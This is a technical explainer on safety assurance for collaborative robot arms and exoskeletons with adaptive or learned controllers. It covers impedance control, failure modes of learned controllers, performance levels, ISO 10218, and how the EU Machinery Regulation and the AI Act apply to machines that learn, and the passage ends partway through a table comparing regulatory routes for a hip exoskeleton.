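# Safety assurance for adaptive controllers in collaborative robots and exoskeletons

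## How adaptive robots act on the human body

A collaborative robot, usually an arm, works beside people without a fence between them. An exoskeleton is a wearable frame that supports or moves the limbs, often with motors at the joints. Factories use collaborative arms to pass parts, drive screws and hold workpieces. Exoskeletons have a wider range of users. *AI in therapeutic and assistive exoskeletons and exosuits* (van der Kooij, van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2025) describes clinical machines that help stroke patients relearn walking, wearable ones that let people with paralysed legs walk at home, and lighter devices, some already on sale, that give partial help at a single joint.

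Collaborative robots and exoskeletons work through physical coupling, which is continuous or intended contact through which robot and person exert forces on each other. Many manufacturers fix how the machine moves before selling it. Others use an adaptive controller, which is control software whose parameters or policy change with data from the user, the task or the surroundings. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that a machine's risk to people is acceptably low. Much of that evidence comes from tests done before sale, so it may no longer hold once an adaptive controller has changed how the machine moves.

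### A robot arm and a hip exoskeleton

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained a tabletop arm to help a seated person build a small chair. The arm fetches bolts and screwdrivers, hands them over and takes the screwdrivers back at the end. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and a written instruction into motion commands, controls the arm using two cameras. The person gives no orders, so the network has to infer from their movements whether they are fitting the seat or the back. It was trained on 100 demonstrations in which a second person steered the arm. In ten trials with the better of two models, someone who had not appeared in those demonstrations completed the chair every time with the arm's help.

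The arm sometimes offers a tool before the person has put out a hand, a fault Xu and colleagues call action leakage. The network plans 16 steps of motion at once, 1.6 seconds at the recorded speed, and the arm carries out the first eight before the network plans again. Some stretches of the demonstrations began while the arm was waiting and continued into the handover, so the network learned to pair an image of an unready person with the start of a handover. Xu and colleagues reduced the fault by correcting the planned motion while the arm was moving. In a study with 16 people, the corrected version worked faster and failed less often than a cautious version that only planned at shorter intervals.

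Song and Kang (2026), in *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay*, built a hip exoskeleton that weighs 4.5 kilograms and applies up to 22 newton-metres of torque to each hip, roughly the turning effect of a 2.2-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre bar. A neural network uses the last second of hip movement to estimate gait phase, the wearer's position in the stride, which runs from 0 per cent when a heel lands to 100 per cent when the same heel lands again. The controller then applies the torque that a stored curve gives for that phase. If the estimate is wrong, the wearer gets a torque suited to a different point in the stride. Nine able-bodied volunteers walked with a knee brace and a metronome to imitate the uneven gait of stroke survivors, and at first the estimate was off by around 15 per cent of the stride. At the quicker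 of the two paces tested, 1.1 seconds a stride, that is about a sixth of a second.

### The control loop

Both machines repeat a loop in which sensors take a reading, software estimates what the person is doing or about to do, and the controller commands a motion or a torque. The hip exoskeleton runs this loop 100 times a second. When the network has not finished a new estimate in time, the software reuses the last one, so the command is sent on time but is based on slightly old information.

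Exoskeleton software often has three levels, in the scheme that van der Kooij and colleagues use. High-level control selects the activity, such as level walking or climbing stairs. Mid-level control computes the torque or joint angle for each instant, and low-level control drives the motor until it delivers that value. Some newer controllers skip activity selection and compute torque directly from sensor readings.

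Estimating intent is the hard step because one sensor reading can have several causes. If a robot arm is holding out a cup and its wrist sensor registers an upward force, the person may have taken hold of the cup or may have brushed it from below. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) describes a method that distinguishes the two by moving the arm slightly up and down. A firm grip resists movement in both directions, while an accidental touch resists in only one. The software fits a simple model of force against motion, estimates the uncertainty of the fit, and updates both 200 times a second from the latest 200 readings. The gripper opens only when the model implies, at 99 per cent confidence, that the person can carry half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects,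 the method succeeded in 97.5 per cent of handovers, over 30 per cent better than two common methods that wait for a change in force. A strong sideways push can still cause an error because the resulting friction resembles a grip.

### Impedance control

A motor under pure position control pushes harder and harder against whatever keeps it from its target, including a person. Impedance control instead makes the robot behave like a chosen spring and damper when someone pushes it. For movement along one line the relation is:

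F = M·a + D·v + K·x

Here F is the force the person applies to the robot, x is the robot's displacement from its intended position, and v and a are the speed and acceleration of that displacement. K is the stiffness, which sets how strongly the robot resists displacement. D is the damping, which resists fast displacement and reduces oscillation, and M is the mass the person feels. *Deep Model Predictive Variable Impedance Control* (2022) treats movement in several directions, where M, D and K become matrices.

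The controller stores the arm's stiffness as a single number, which sets how hard the arm pushes back when someone moves it a given distance from its intended position. At 500 newtons per metre, a person holding the arm two centimetres away feels a steady 10 newtons, a mild nudge about equal to the weight of a one-kilogram bag. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same displacement produces 40 newtons, which is a firm shove.

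Low stiffness makes contact gentle, but it leaves a robot arm imprecise and an exoskeleton too weak to support its wearer, so many controllers vary stiffness and damping during a task. *Variable impedance control and learning* (Abu-Dakka and Saveriano, 2020) reviews ways of doing this, with and without machine learning. *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that sets an exoskeleton's reference movement, stiffness and damping for nine kinds of motion. Stiffening a spring under load adds energy to it, so Ma and colleagues limit the network's changes in stiffness to keep the coupled system of wearer and exoskeleton stable.

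### Why coupling differs from working near a robot

A robot that only works near people can rely on distance for safety, because a scanner detects someone approaching and the robot slows or stops before they meet. Distance can't protect someone wearing an exoskeleton, which is strapped to the body, or taking part in a handover, which requires contact. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that separation and speed limits remain essential in industrial work, but that a robot which only avoids people may halt or withdraw so often that collaboration becomes impossible. Where contact is normal, the robot has to protect people by limiting the force and pressure of that contact.

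The person adapts as well. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, a review by Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), treats the human as an uncertain and equal element of the control loop. When the wearer of the hip exoskeleton feels a push, they change their stride, which changes the hip angles the network uses to compute the next push. A bench test with a dummy leg would miss this response. Van der Kooij and colleagues cite research in which ankle exoskeletons changed how the wearers' muscles worked together. They also cite findings that controllers built from data can work well in undisturbed walking but amplify the effect of an outside disturbance.

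Cutting the power usually makes a free-standing robot arm safe, unless it has trapped a hand, but it can endanger someone wearing an exoskeleton. Since January 2015, an arm at Audi's Ingolstadt plant has lifted coolant tanks out of a deep box and passed them to assembly workers, according to Audi's *High-tech on the assembly line*. Sensors in its foam covering detect when a worker comes close or touches it, and shut off the electric drive if necessary. An exoskeleton, however, may be holding its wearer up. The ankle device in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) supplied up to 54 newton-metres of torque, about 50 to 75 per cent of what the participants' own ankles produced. Wearers who are used to such help and lose it mid-step must make up the difference at once. A paralysed person in a fully supporting exoskeleton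 cannot do this, and people with spinal cord injuries generally need somebody beside them for safety when they use one. Designers therefore have to consider the wearer's balance when they choose the safe state, which is the condition the machine enters after a fault.

### Four ways behaviour can change

Behaviour can change without any change to the software, and an assessor who only compares software versions will miss it.

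| Kind of change | What happens to the software | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the user | A few settings take new values; the program stays the same | One |
| Frozen learned controller in new conditions | Nothing; only the behaviour changes | Any that meet those conditions |
| On-device learning | The controller's learned parameters change in service | One, each in its own way |
| Update from the maker | The maker replaces settings, learned parameters or program | All that receive it |

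Tuning is the easiest of these to examine in advance. Slade and colleagues used an optimiser to adjust settings such as the peak torque and how quickly the torque rises while people walked outdoors for an hour. Compared with normal shoes, the tuned device raised walking speed by 9 per cent and cut the energy needed to walk a given distance by 17 per cent. Each setting has an allowed range, so a tester can try the extremes before anyone buys the device. Testing the extremes matters because the optimiser reached the maximum peak torque for several participants.

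A frozen learned controller, whose parameters no longer change once it is in use, can still behave in ways its maker did not expect. *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to estimate the turning effort of the wearer's hips and knees, and an exoskeleton that supplied a fraction of it. The estimates were scored with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On nine activities kept out of the training data, the network averaged 0.83 at the hip and 0.85 at the knee. Three users then tried eight more unusual activities, including burpees and a mimed basketball layup, and the hip scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.24. The exoskeleton still pushed in the right direction, but the size and shape of its assistance became less accurate. Average scores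 reveal little about such cases, and Molinaro and colleagues note that a network whose workings nobody can inspect might produce large, erroneous estimates. Across roughly ten million instants of use, they found large errors to be uncommon in the activities they tested. Action leakage in the chair-building arm is another example of unexpected behavior from a frozen controller, since its network did not change between a well-timed handover and a premature one.

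On-device learning keeps changing the controller while the machine is in use. At every third heel strike, Song and Kang's exoskeleton retrains the last layer of its network on the wearer's two latest strides, and the update takes effect about 1.5 seconds later. Retraining reduced the error from 15 per cent to below 10 per cent after the first task, but it also caused forgetting. When volunteers changed speed or slope after five minutes of level walking at one speed, a version that learned only from the latest strides misjudged the gait phase by 8.0 per cent on average, compared with 4.9 per cent for a version that also retrained on stored samples from earlier tasks. The torque errors, 1.18 and 0.84 newton-metres, were small compared with the motor's 22, and none of the volunteers had a real impairment. The device's response therefore depended on where its wearer had just been walking, which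 matters for assurance.

Test length also matters. Song and Kang compared their method of choosing rehearsal samples with two versions that kept a random selection. After ten minutes of level walking, all three performed about equally well. In a simulated three-hour walk, the torque error of the random versions rose to about 1.3 newton-metres, while that of Song and Kang's method stayed near 0.9. All three would have passed a ten-minute acceptance test. The experiment also relied on a treadmill with force plates to mark each heel strike. Outside the laboratory, another sensor would have to do this, and any errors in its readings would enter the training data.

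A manufacturer's update can change every machine in service overnight, even if the learned model stays the same. Xu and colleagues ran a trained model's motions 1.5 times faster, which shortened a block-placing task from 71 to 63 seconds. If a manufacturer released that setting as an update, any arm that reached 1.5 times its previous speed would carry 2.25 times the kinetic energy into a collision.

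### Safety functions and learned components

Some everyday words have narrower meanings in machinery safety. Pagliarani and colleagues follow the usage in which harm means injury or damage to a person's health, and risk combines the severity of possible harm with its likelihood. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a strap that presses on the skin. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as a monitored speed limit. The performance level (PL) grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. PL d allows a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper end, ten thousand machines each running 2,000 hours a year would have about 20 dangerous failures a year in total. Certification, in the broad sense, is any formal acceptance before sale, whether the maker's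 own declaration, a third party's examination or a regulator's clearance.

A learned component can help with a robot's task or perform a safety function. In Audi's arm, finding the coolant tank with a camera and adjusting to the worker's pace are part of the task, while the foam covering and its sensors perform a safety function. If a maker replaced the camera software with a neural network and the network misjudged a tank, the worker might get the part late or not at all, but the covering would still cut the drive on contact. If a network instead used the covering's signals to classify touches as intended or accidental, and left the drive running for intended ones, misclassifying an accidental touch would remove the protection. That network would therefore have to meet the demands on a safety function.

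Estimates of human intent fall far short of those demands. The 97.5 per cent success rate in the handovers of Li and colleagues means one failure in 40. At one handover a minute, that is 1.5 failures an hour, over a million times the most that PL d permits. The comparison is rough, because most failed handovers endanger nobody and a performance level covers failures of the protection, not failed handovers in general. Still, it explains why a designer would want something simpler than an intent estimator to guard the person. The danger also depends on the object, since the same release software that causes a nuisance by letting go of a plastic cup too early would create a hazard with a scalpel.

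In an exoskeleton, the task is harder to separate from the safety function because the task itself is to apply force to the body. If the designers of the hip exoskeleton could show that a torque of 22 newton-metres would not make any intended wearer fall, even at the worst moment of the stride, the gait network would perform only a task, and whatever limits the torque to that value would perform the safety function. Otherwise, correct timing would be a safety function, and the gait network, which changes at every third heel strike, would be performing it.

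## Finding the rules for a collaborative robot that learns

Much of what a maker has to prove, and to whom, also depends on whether the learned component performs a task or a safety function. For a collaborative arm in a European factory, the requirements come from ISO 10218, a voluntary international standard for industrial robots, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is binding. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and contains provisions on machines that learn. Under harmonisation, once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

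### Who answers for the robot, the application and the cell

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, replacing those of 2011. Part 1 covers the robot alone. Part 2 covers the application, which is the robot together with its gripper, workpieces and task, and the cell, which adds the surrounding machines and safeguards. ISO (2025) treats the bare robot as partly completed machinery because it has no specific use until it is given a gripper and a task. The manufacturer is responsible for the robot, and the integrator, the company that turns it into a working installation, is responsible for the application and the cell.

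European law divides responsibility in the same way. Under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a manufacturer of partly completed machinery supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator then assesses the risks of the complete machine, signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as an integrator.

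Training makes it harder to separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the integrator's. An integrator who trained an arm by demonstration for one job in a furniture factory, as Xu and colleagues did in the laboratory, would be defining the application and would be responsible for the result, even if the manufacturer had supplied the untrained network. The manufacturer also cannot treat an arm as unfinished just because the trained network will be downloaded later. The legal definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for a specific application its manufacturer foresees.

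Which rules apply also depends on the setting. Part 2 of the standard excludes medical robots, aids for physically impaired people, consumer products and service robots that the public can access, so it covers a chair-building arm in a factory but not in a living room. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype can do well in published trials without anyone having assessed it as a product.

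### Safety functions, robot classes and contact

The biggest change for control systems concerns how reliable each safety function has to be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee, explains it. The 2011 edition demanded PL d for safety-related control functions across the board, along with a structure called category 3, in which a single fault does not disable the protection. The new Part 2 has an annex that lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each one a default level. Four of them show the pattern:

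| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that protective devices control cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The enabling function uses a switch that a worker holds while close to the moving robot, and letting go of it stops the arm. A designer may depart from a default level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment and with more documentation. The annex works well as a checklist for an adaptive controller. For each function, an assessor can ask whether anything the robot learns could delay, weaken or switch off the protection.

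Part 1 now divides industrial robots into two classes. Class I covers very weak robots that, on a reasonable assessment, pose no significant hazard. Their control functions usually need only PL b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Class II covers all other industrial robots, which are the vast majority. The new edition also includes a test for a Class I robot's maximum force, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute. If small motors rather than software set that maximum, learning cannot raise it. A Class I arm would then be the easiest robot to try an adaptive controller on.

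ISO has moved its requirements for collaborative robots from a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, into the main standard, ISO 10218. Part 1 contains the requirements for the robot and Part 2 those for the application. They cover hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm; speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm slows or stops as someone approaches; and power and force limiting (PFL), in which the robot may touch a person but the force and pressure stay under set limits. These limits differ for quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part, and transient contact, where the body part can recoil. Pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad contact with the arm or its padding.

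### What ISO 10218 leaves open about learning

None of the published lists of main changes mentions machine learning or adaptive control. ANSI's list covers topics from operating modes and robot classes to cybersecurity. Umbreit's also includes a new "normal stop" function, meant partly to keep workers from misusing the emergency stop, and requirements for grippers and manual loading stations. In The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the responsible ISO working group, says automation is advancing at lightning speed, but the improvements she names are clarity and structure. Learning was evidently not a main subject of the revision, which took nearly eight years, but a list of changes can leave out a sub-clause, so an assessor should still search the text.

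This matters little when the learned component only performs a task, because the reduced-speed function has to keep the arm at or below its limit whether a hand-written program or a neural network controls the motion. It becomes a problem when the learned component provides the protection. Engineers usually calculate a performance level from the failure rates of parts, the degree of redundancy and the share of faults that built-in checks detect. A network can overlook a person in an unfamiliar coat while all its hardware works as designed, so this calculation does not cover such errors. A designer could calculate that the hardware reaches PL d and still know very little about how often the network will be wrong.

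The Commission published the references of both parts on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The presumption of conformity that makers gained therefore applies only to machines they put on the market before that date. Those machines may stay on sale afterwards, but makers need a reference under the new law to get the same presumption for later ones.

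The United States adopts the standard as R15.06, the national robot safety standard of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body. A3 has issued the revised version as R15.06-2025. US law has no counterpart to the CE mark for industrial robots, so a US integrator works from much the same list of safety functions as a European one, but without the European provisions on learning.

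### What the Machinery Regulation asks of machines that learn

Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists the products for which they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products. Two of the six entries concern learning. Point 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Point 6 covers machinery with such a system embedded in it, if the system has not been put on the market separately, and applies only to that system. For example, a notified body would have to examine a person detector that learns inside a robot cell, but not the rest of the cell.

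The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a specimen and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, the notified body examines each unit individually. On-device learning fits badly with the first procedure, because a unit that matched the specimen when it left the factory starts to differ from it as soon as it learns.

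The Commission can move a product category out of Part A as knowledge improves. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Good standards for learned safety functions could therefore eventually let manufacturers assess these functions themselves.

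Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the health and safety requirements themselves. Several apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, even if the learned part protects nobody:

- The risk assessment has to include hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
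- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine has to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

Section 1.2.1 adds a rule for all control systems. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Further provisions on data recording and substantial modification cover what happens after sale.

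The rule on settings is a conditional ban. A robot may learn to hold a screwdriver two centimetres higher for a tall worker, but it may not learn to raise its force limit. A manufacturer can satisfy the rule by storing the safety settings where the learning software cannot write to them, or by showing that every value the software can reach is harmless. The second approach suits tuning within fixed ranges, but it is much harder for a network with millions of parameters because nobody can try every combination.

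The movement-space requirement is easier to check, but it protects less than it appears to when the robot and worker are physically coupled. A boundary around the bench limits where the arm can go, and a list of permitted tasks limits what it does there, but neither limits how hard it presses. An arm that has learned to push a part firmly into a worker's palm may still be performing its defined task in its defined space. Protection has to come from the general duty to prevent hazardous situations and, in practice, from force limits that the learning cannot alter.

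### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Nobody disputes that on-device learning qualifies, but people disagree about whether frozen learned controllers and detectors do. This matters a great deal commercially because most networks in products are frozen.

The testing company Intertek takes the broad view. In its *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), Pierrick Balaire argues that the Regulation concerns a system's capability, not when it learned. A trained network responds to new patterns in ways nobody programmed, and Balaire regards this as behaviour that evolved during training and appears in use. On this reading, even a policy that engineers trained by trial and error and then froze would need assessment by a notified body if it performed a safety function.

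The criteria for Part A give this broad reading some support, because missing standards and uncertain risk assessment methods are as much a problem for a frozen network as for one that is still learning. For example, a manufacturer may fail to predict the kind of uneven accuracy that Molinaro and colleagues' frozen exoskeleton controller showed in unusual activities. Intertek sells assurance for AI systems, so the broad reading would bring it customers. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument against the legal text.

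The text favours the narrow reading. Points 5 and 6 refer both to self-evolving behaviour and to machine learning approaches, and *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats these as two separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving" would add almost nothing. Annex III also points to change after sale, which a network that is fixed before sale does not undergo. It requires manufacturers to consider an "intended evolution" over the machine's lifecycle that they can foresee when they sell it, and to control changes during "the machinery or related product learning phase".

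The narrow reading is more natural, but the broad reading better serves the purpose of the list. A manufacturer choosing today should also consider the consequences of being wrong. Hiring a notified body unnecessarily wastes money and some months. If an authority later takes the broad view, a manufacturer who signed a declaration without a notified body will have sold machines without the required assessment and may have to withdraw them.

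The Commission's forthcoming guide to the Regulation could settle the matter in practice, although such guides do not bind courts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a subgroup has been drafting the part on AI-based safety functions, but that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft in October 2026. The Commission's machinery experts endorsed four other chapters on 5 November. One covers control systems, but only the parts of section 1.2.1 on outside influences and logs, not the rule on learning phases. The Commission was still aiming to publish the full guide by the end of 2026, weeks before the Regulation applies.

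### The Digital Omnibus and the missing AI requirements

Until July 2026, a manufacturer of AI-based safety components for machinery expected to follow both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and if the product needs third-party assessment. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by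 2 August 2028.

Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. Few are available yet. According to IBF Solutions, the first such reference appeared on 14 October 2026, for EN 18286, a standard on quality management. A quality management standard helps a company organise its work and keep records, but it doesn't specify how often a detector may miss a person.

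The official reasons for the change are that the two laws might overlap and that machinery, given its specific nature, is better served by its own rules. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the result as a shift from dual compliance to a model in which the sector's own law takes priority. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, citing competitiveness. The German occupational-safety body KAN writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

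Trade unions object that workers must now wait for protections whose content nobody knows. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a worker, leaving no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways of avoiding duplicate work, and that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

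Their point about standards is sound, but the wait comes from the Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2027 to August 2028 for all regulated products, including lifts and medical devices. Machinery would have had to wait just as long if it had not been moved. The move does make machinery dependent on the Commission. If the delegated act is late or thin, there is no directly applicable duty in its place. Ståhl and Romani's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is true of data governance and bias, but manufacturers of learning machines already face the rules on foreseeable evolution, movement space and third-party assessment.

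The digital-rights network EDRi raises a different objection in *AI Omnibus deal*, arguing that machinery law deals with physical safety and was never meant to cover work pace, monitoring or a worker's ability to challenge a decision. An arm that adapts its rhythm to the person beside it could raise all three issues. The gap is smaller than EDRi's argument suggests, because Annex III calls for designers to avoid a machine-determined work rate, and the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses still includes systems that monitor workers' performance. But an integrator who measures only force and speed would miss these issues.

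The delegated act will apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so that law's definition of a safety component still matters for machinery. The Omnibus narrowed the definition slightly, so that a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers someone, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, give the example of software that adjusts a household gas burner to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if the appliance is built so that an error could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

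### Guidance on functional safety and AI

ISO 10218 has no method for judging a learned safety function, so designers have to use other guidance, mainly ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing AI-based safety functions. The report covers the properties and risk factors of AI inside a safety function, methods for dealing with them, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, the usual arrangement for a robot with a learned planner.

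TR 5469 sorts AI techniques by how well existing safety standards cover them. Engineers can develop and review some techniques with those standards alone. Others need additional verification methods, and some have no known set of adequate methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in the first group. A deep network that interprets camera images needs additional measures, such as evidence about its training data, tests under unfamiliar conditions and a monitor that detects inputs unlike those in training.

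A technical report is only informative, and ISO and IEC planned the three-part TS 22440 series as the follow-up, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and worked examples in part 3. Under European law, only harmonised standards and common specifications that the Commission adopts give a presumption of conformity, so even a finished technical specification does not. A manufacturer can use the report and the series to organise the evidence for a notified body, but can't rely on declaring compliance with them alone.

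The 2021 technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 covers what machine learning means for ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. The draft of the next ISO 12100 incorporates the report's content and addresses unintended, self-developing behaviour. If adopted, the draft would bring machine learning into a standard that practically every machine builder uses.

### One arm with a learned planner

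Suppose an integrator installs a collaborative arm that hands screwdrivers to a worker at a bench. A neural network plans the arm's motion. A conventional speed monitor, running on separate safety hardware, reads the joint positions, calculates the tool's speed and triggers a protective stop if it exceeds 250 millimetres per second. The network has no access to the monitor's settings.

The planner gets the screwdriver to the worker, which is a task and not a safety function, so points 5 and 6 do not apply to it. The speed monitor and the protective stop are the safety functions. Each has a default of PL d, which engineers know how to demonstrate for conventional hardware and software. Unless the cell falls under Annex I for another reason, the integrator can carry out the conformity assessment without a notified body.

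This holds only if the planner has no protective role. The assessor can check this by imagining the network replaced with a source of the worst commands the motors could follow, and asking whether the worker would still be safe. The speed monitor would stop a fast swing but not an arm that slowly pins a hand against the bench, so the integrator also needs a force limit independent of the planner. If the arm arrived too early, as Xu and colleagues' arm sometimes did, the monitor would not detect the error as long as the speed was permitted.

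Such an assessment most easily goes wrong in its treatment of the screwdriver's tip. If the network always presents the handle first because every demonstration did, the tip may never have come near anyone in testing. Speed and force limits for a blunt gripper do not make a pointed tip safe. If the risk assessment relies on the network to keep presenting the handle first, the network is performing a safety function, even if the integrator does not call it one. A holder that covers the tip would remove that reliance, so the planner would no longer have a safety function.

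If the planner keeps learning in service, the duties for self-evolving machines apply even though it has no safety function. The integrator has to foresee how the planner's motions may develop, confine it to a defined task and space, and make correction possible at all times. Under the broad reading, the same duties would apply to a frozen planner. Most of them would take little work to meet here, because the conventional limits on speed, force and position already hold for any motion the planner could generate.

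### The same arm with a learned person detector

Now suppose the integrator wants the arm to work faster when nobody is near. A camera watches the area, and a network detects whether anyone is there. The arm slows to 250 millimetres per second when the network detects a person and otherwise moves at several times that speed. People now rely on the network for protection, because the arm will stay fast if the network overlooks someone. The network performs a safety function under the Machinery Regulation and is a safety component as the AI Act defines the term.

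The default is again PL d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If people enter the area 60 times an hour and the network fails to detect one entry in 10,000, it will miss one about every 167 hours, or roughly every four working weeks. That is 6,000 times the permitted rate. To stay within the limit, the network could miss no more than one entry in 60 million.

The procedure depends on how the detector reaches the market, whether it keeps learning and, for a frozen network, which reading of the law is right:

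| Detector | Keeps learning | Frozen, broad reading | Frozen, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body | Notified body | Maker may assess alone only if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Built into the cell by the integrator | Notified body, for the detector only | Notified body, for the detector only | Integrator may assess alone, unless the cell is listed for another reason |

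A detector sold separately has its own entry in Part B of Annex I, which covers protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves, without a notified body, only if they build them to harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover every relevant requirement. A standard for light curtains or laser scanners is unlikely to cover a network's training data or its errors on unfamiliar images, so the maker of a frozen detector would probably need a notified body under either reading.

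The dispute matters most for the frozen detector that an integrator builds into a cell. Under the narrow reading, no third party has to assess it, and because the AI Act's high-risk class depends on third-party assessment, the Commission's future AI requirements might not apply to it either. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* finds that the draft guidelines interpret the third-party condition broadly, so this exemption may not last. Integrators would still have to meet the health and safety requirements and show for themselves that the detector is reliable enough.

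On-device learning makes the detector even harder to justify. If the detector learned from a week in which the worker always wore an orange vest, it might become worse at detecting a visitor in grey. Section 1.2.1 prohibits any such change that could lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer would have to show that no possible week of data could weaken detection. It is far simpler to freeze the network and test each new version before release.

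The integrator can avoid most of these difficulties with a conventional laser scanner that slows the arm whenever anything enters the area. The network can then slow the arm a little earlier when it detects someone approaching, so the scanner intervenes less often. If the network misses a person, the scanner still slows the arm. The scanner reduces productivity, because it also slows the arm for a trolley or a cardboard box.

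## Finding the rules for an exoskeleton that adapts to its wearer

The maker of an exoskeleton has to decide what the device is for before looking up any rules, because the same motors and code fall under different laws depending on whether the maker sells them to treat a patient, relieve a warehouse worker or help a hiker uphill.

### One hip exoskeleton sold three ways

*Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a device that could plausibly enter all three markets. Its developers used trial and error in simulation to train a neural network that times the assistance at both hips. The network runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and two worn sensors measure hip movement 100 times a second. Once the network is trained, the software tunes the strength of the assistance to the wearer, who walks for 30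 seconds with each of two torque profiles and says which felt better.

American and European regulators judge intended use largely by what the maker claims in labels, instructions and advertising. This exoskeleton is a medical device if its maker markets it to people whose legs are weak after a stroke, but generally not if the maker markets it as a way to make hikes less tiring.

| Sold as | United States | European Union |
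|---|---|---|
| Medical device for people with weakened legs | Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale | Medical Device Regulation, normally with a notified body, and the AI Act |
| Workplace aid | No approval before sale; employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards | Machinery Regulation, and possibly the rules on protective equipment |
| Consumer product | No approval before sale; the maker must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Machinery Regulation, with general product safety law filling the gaps |

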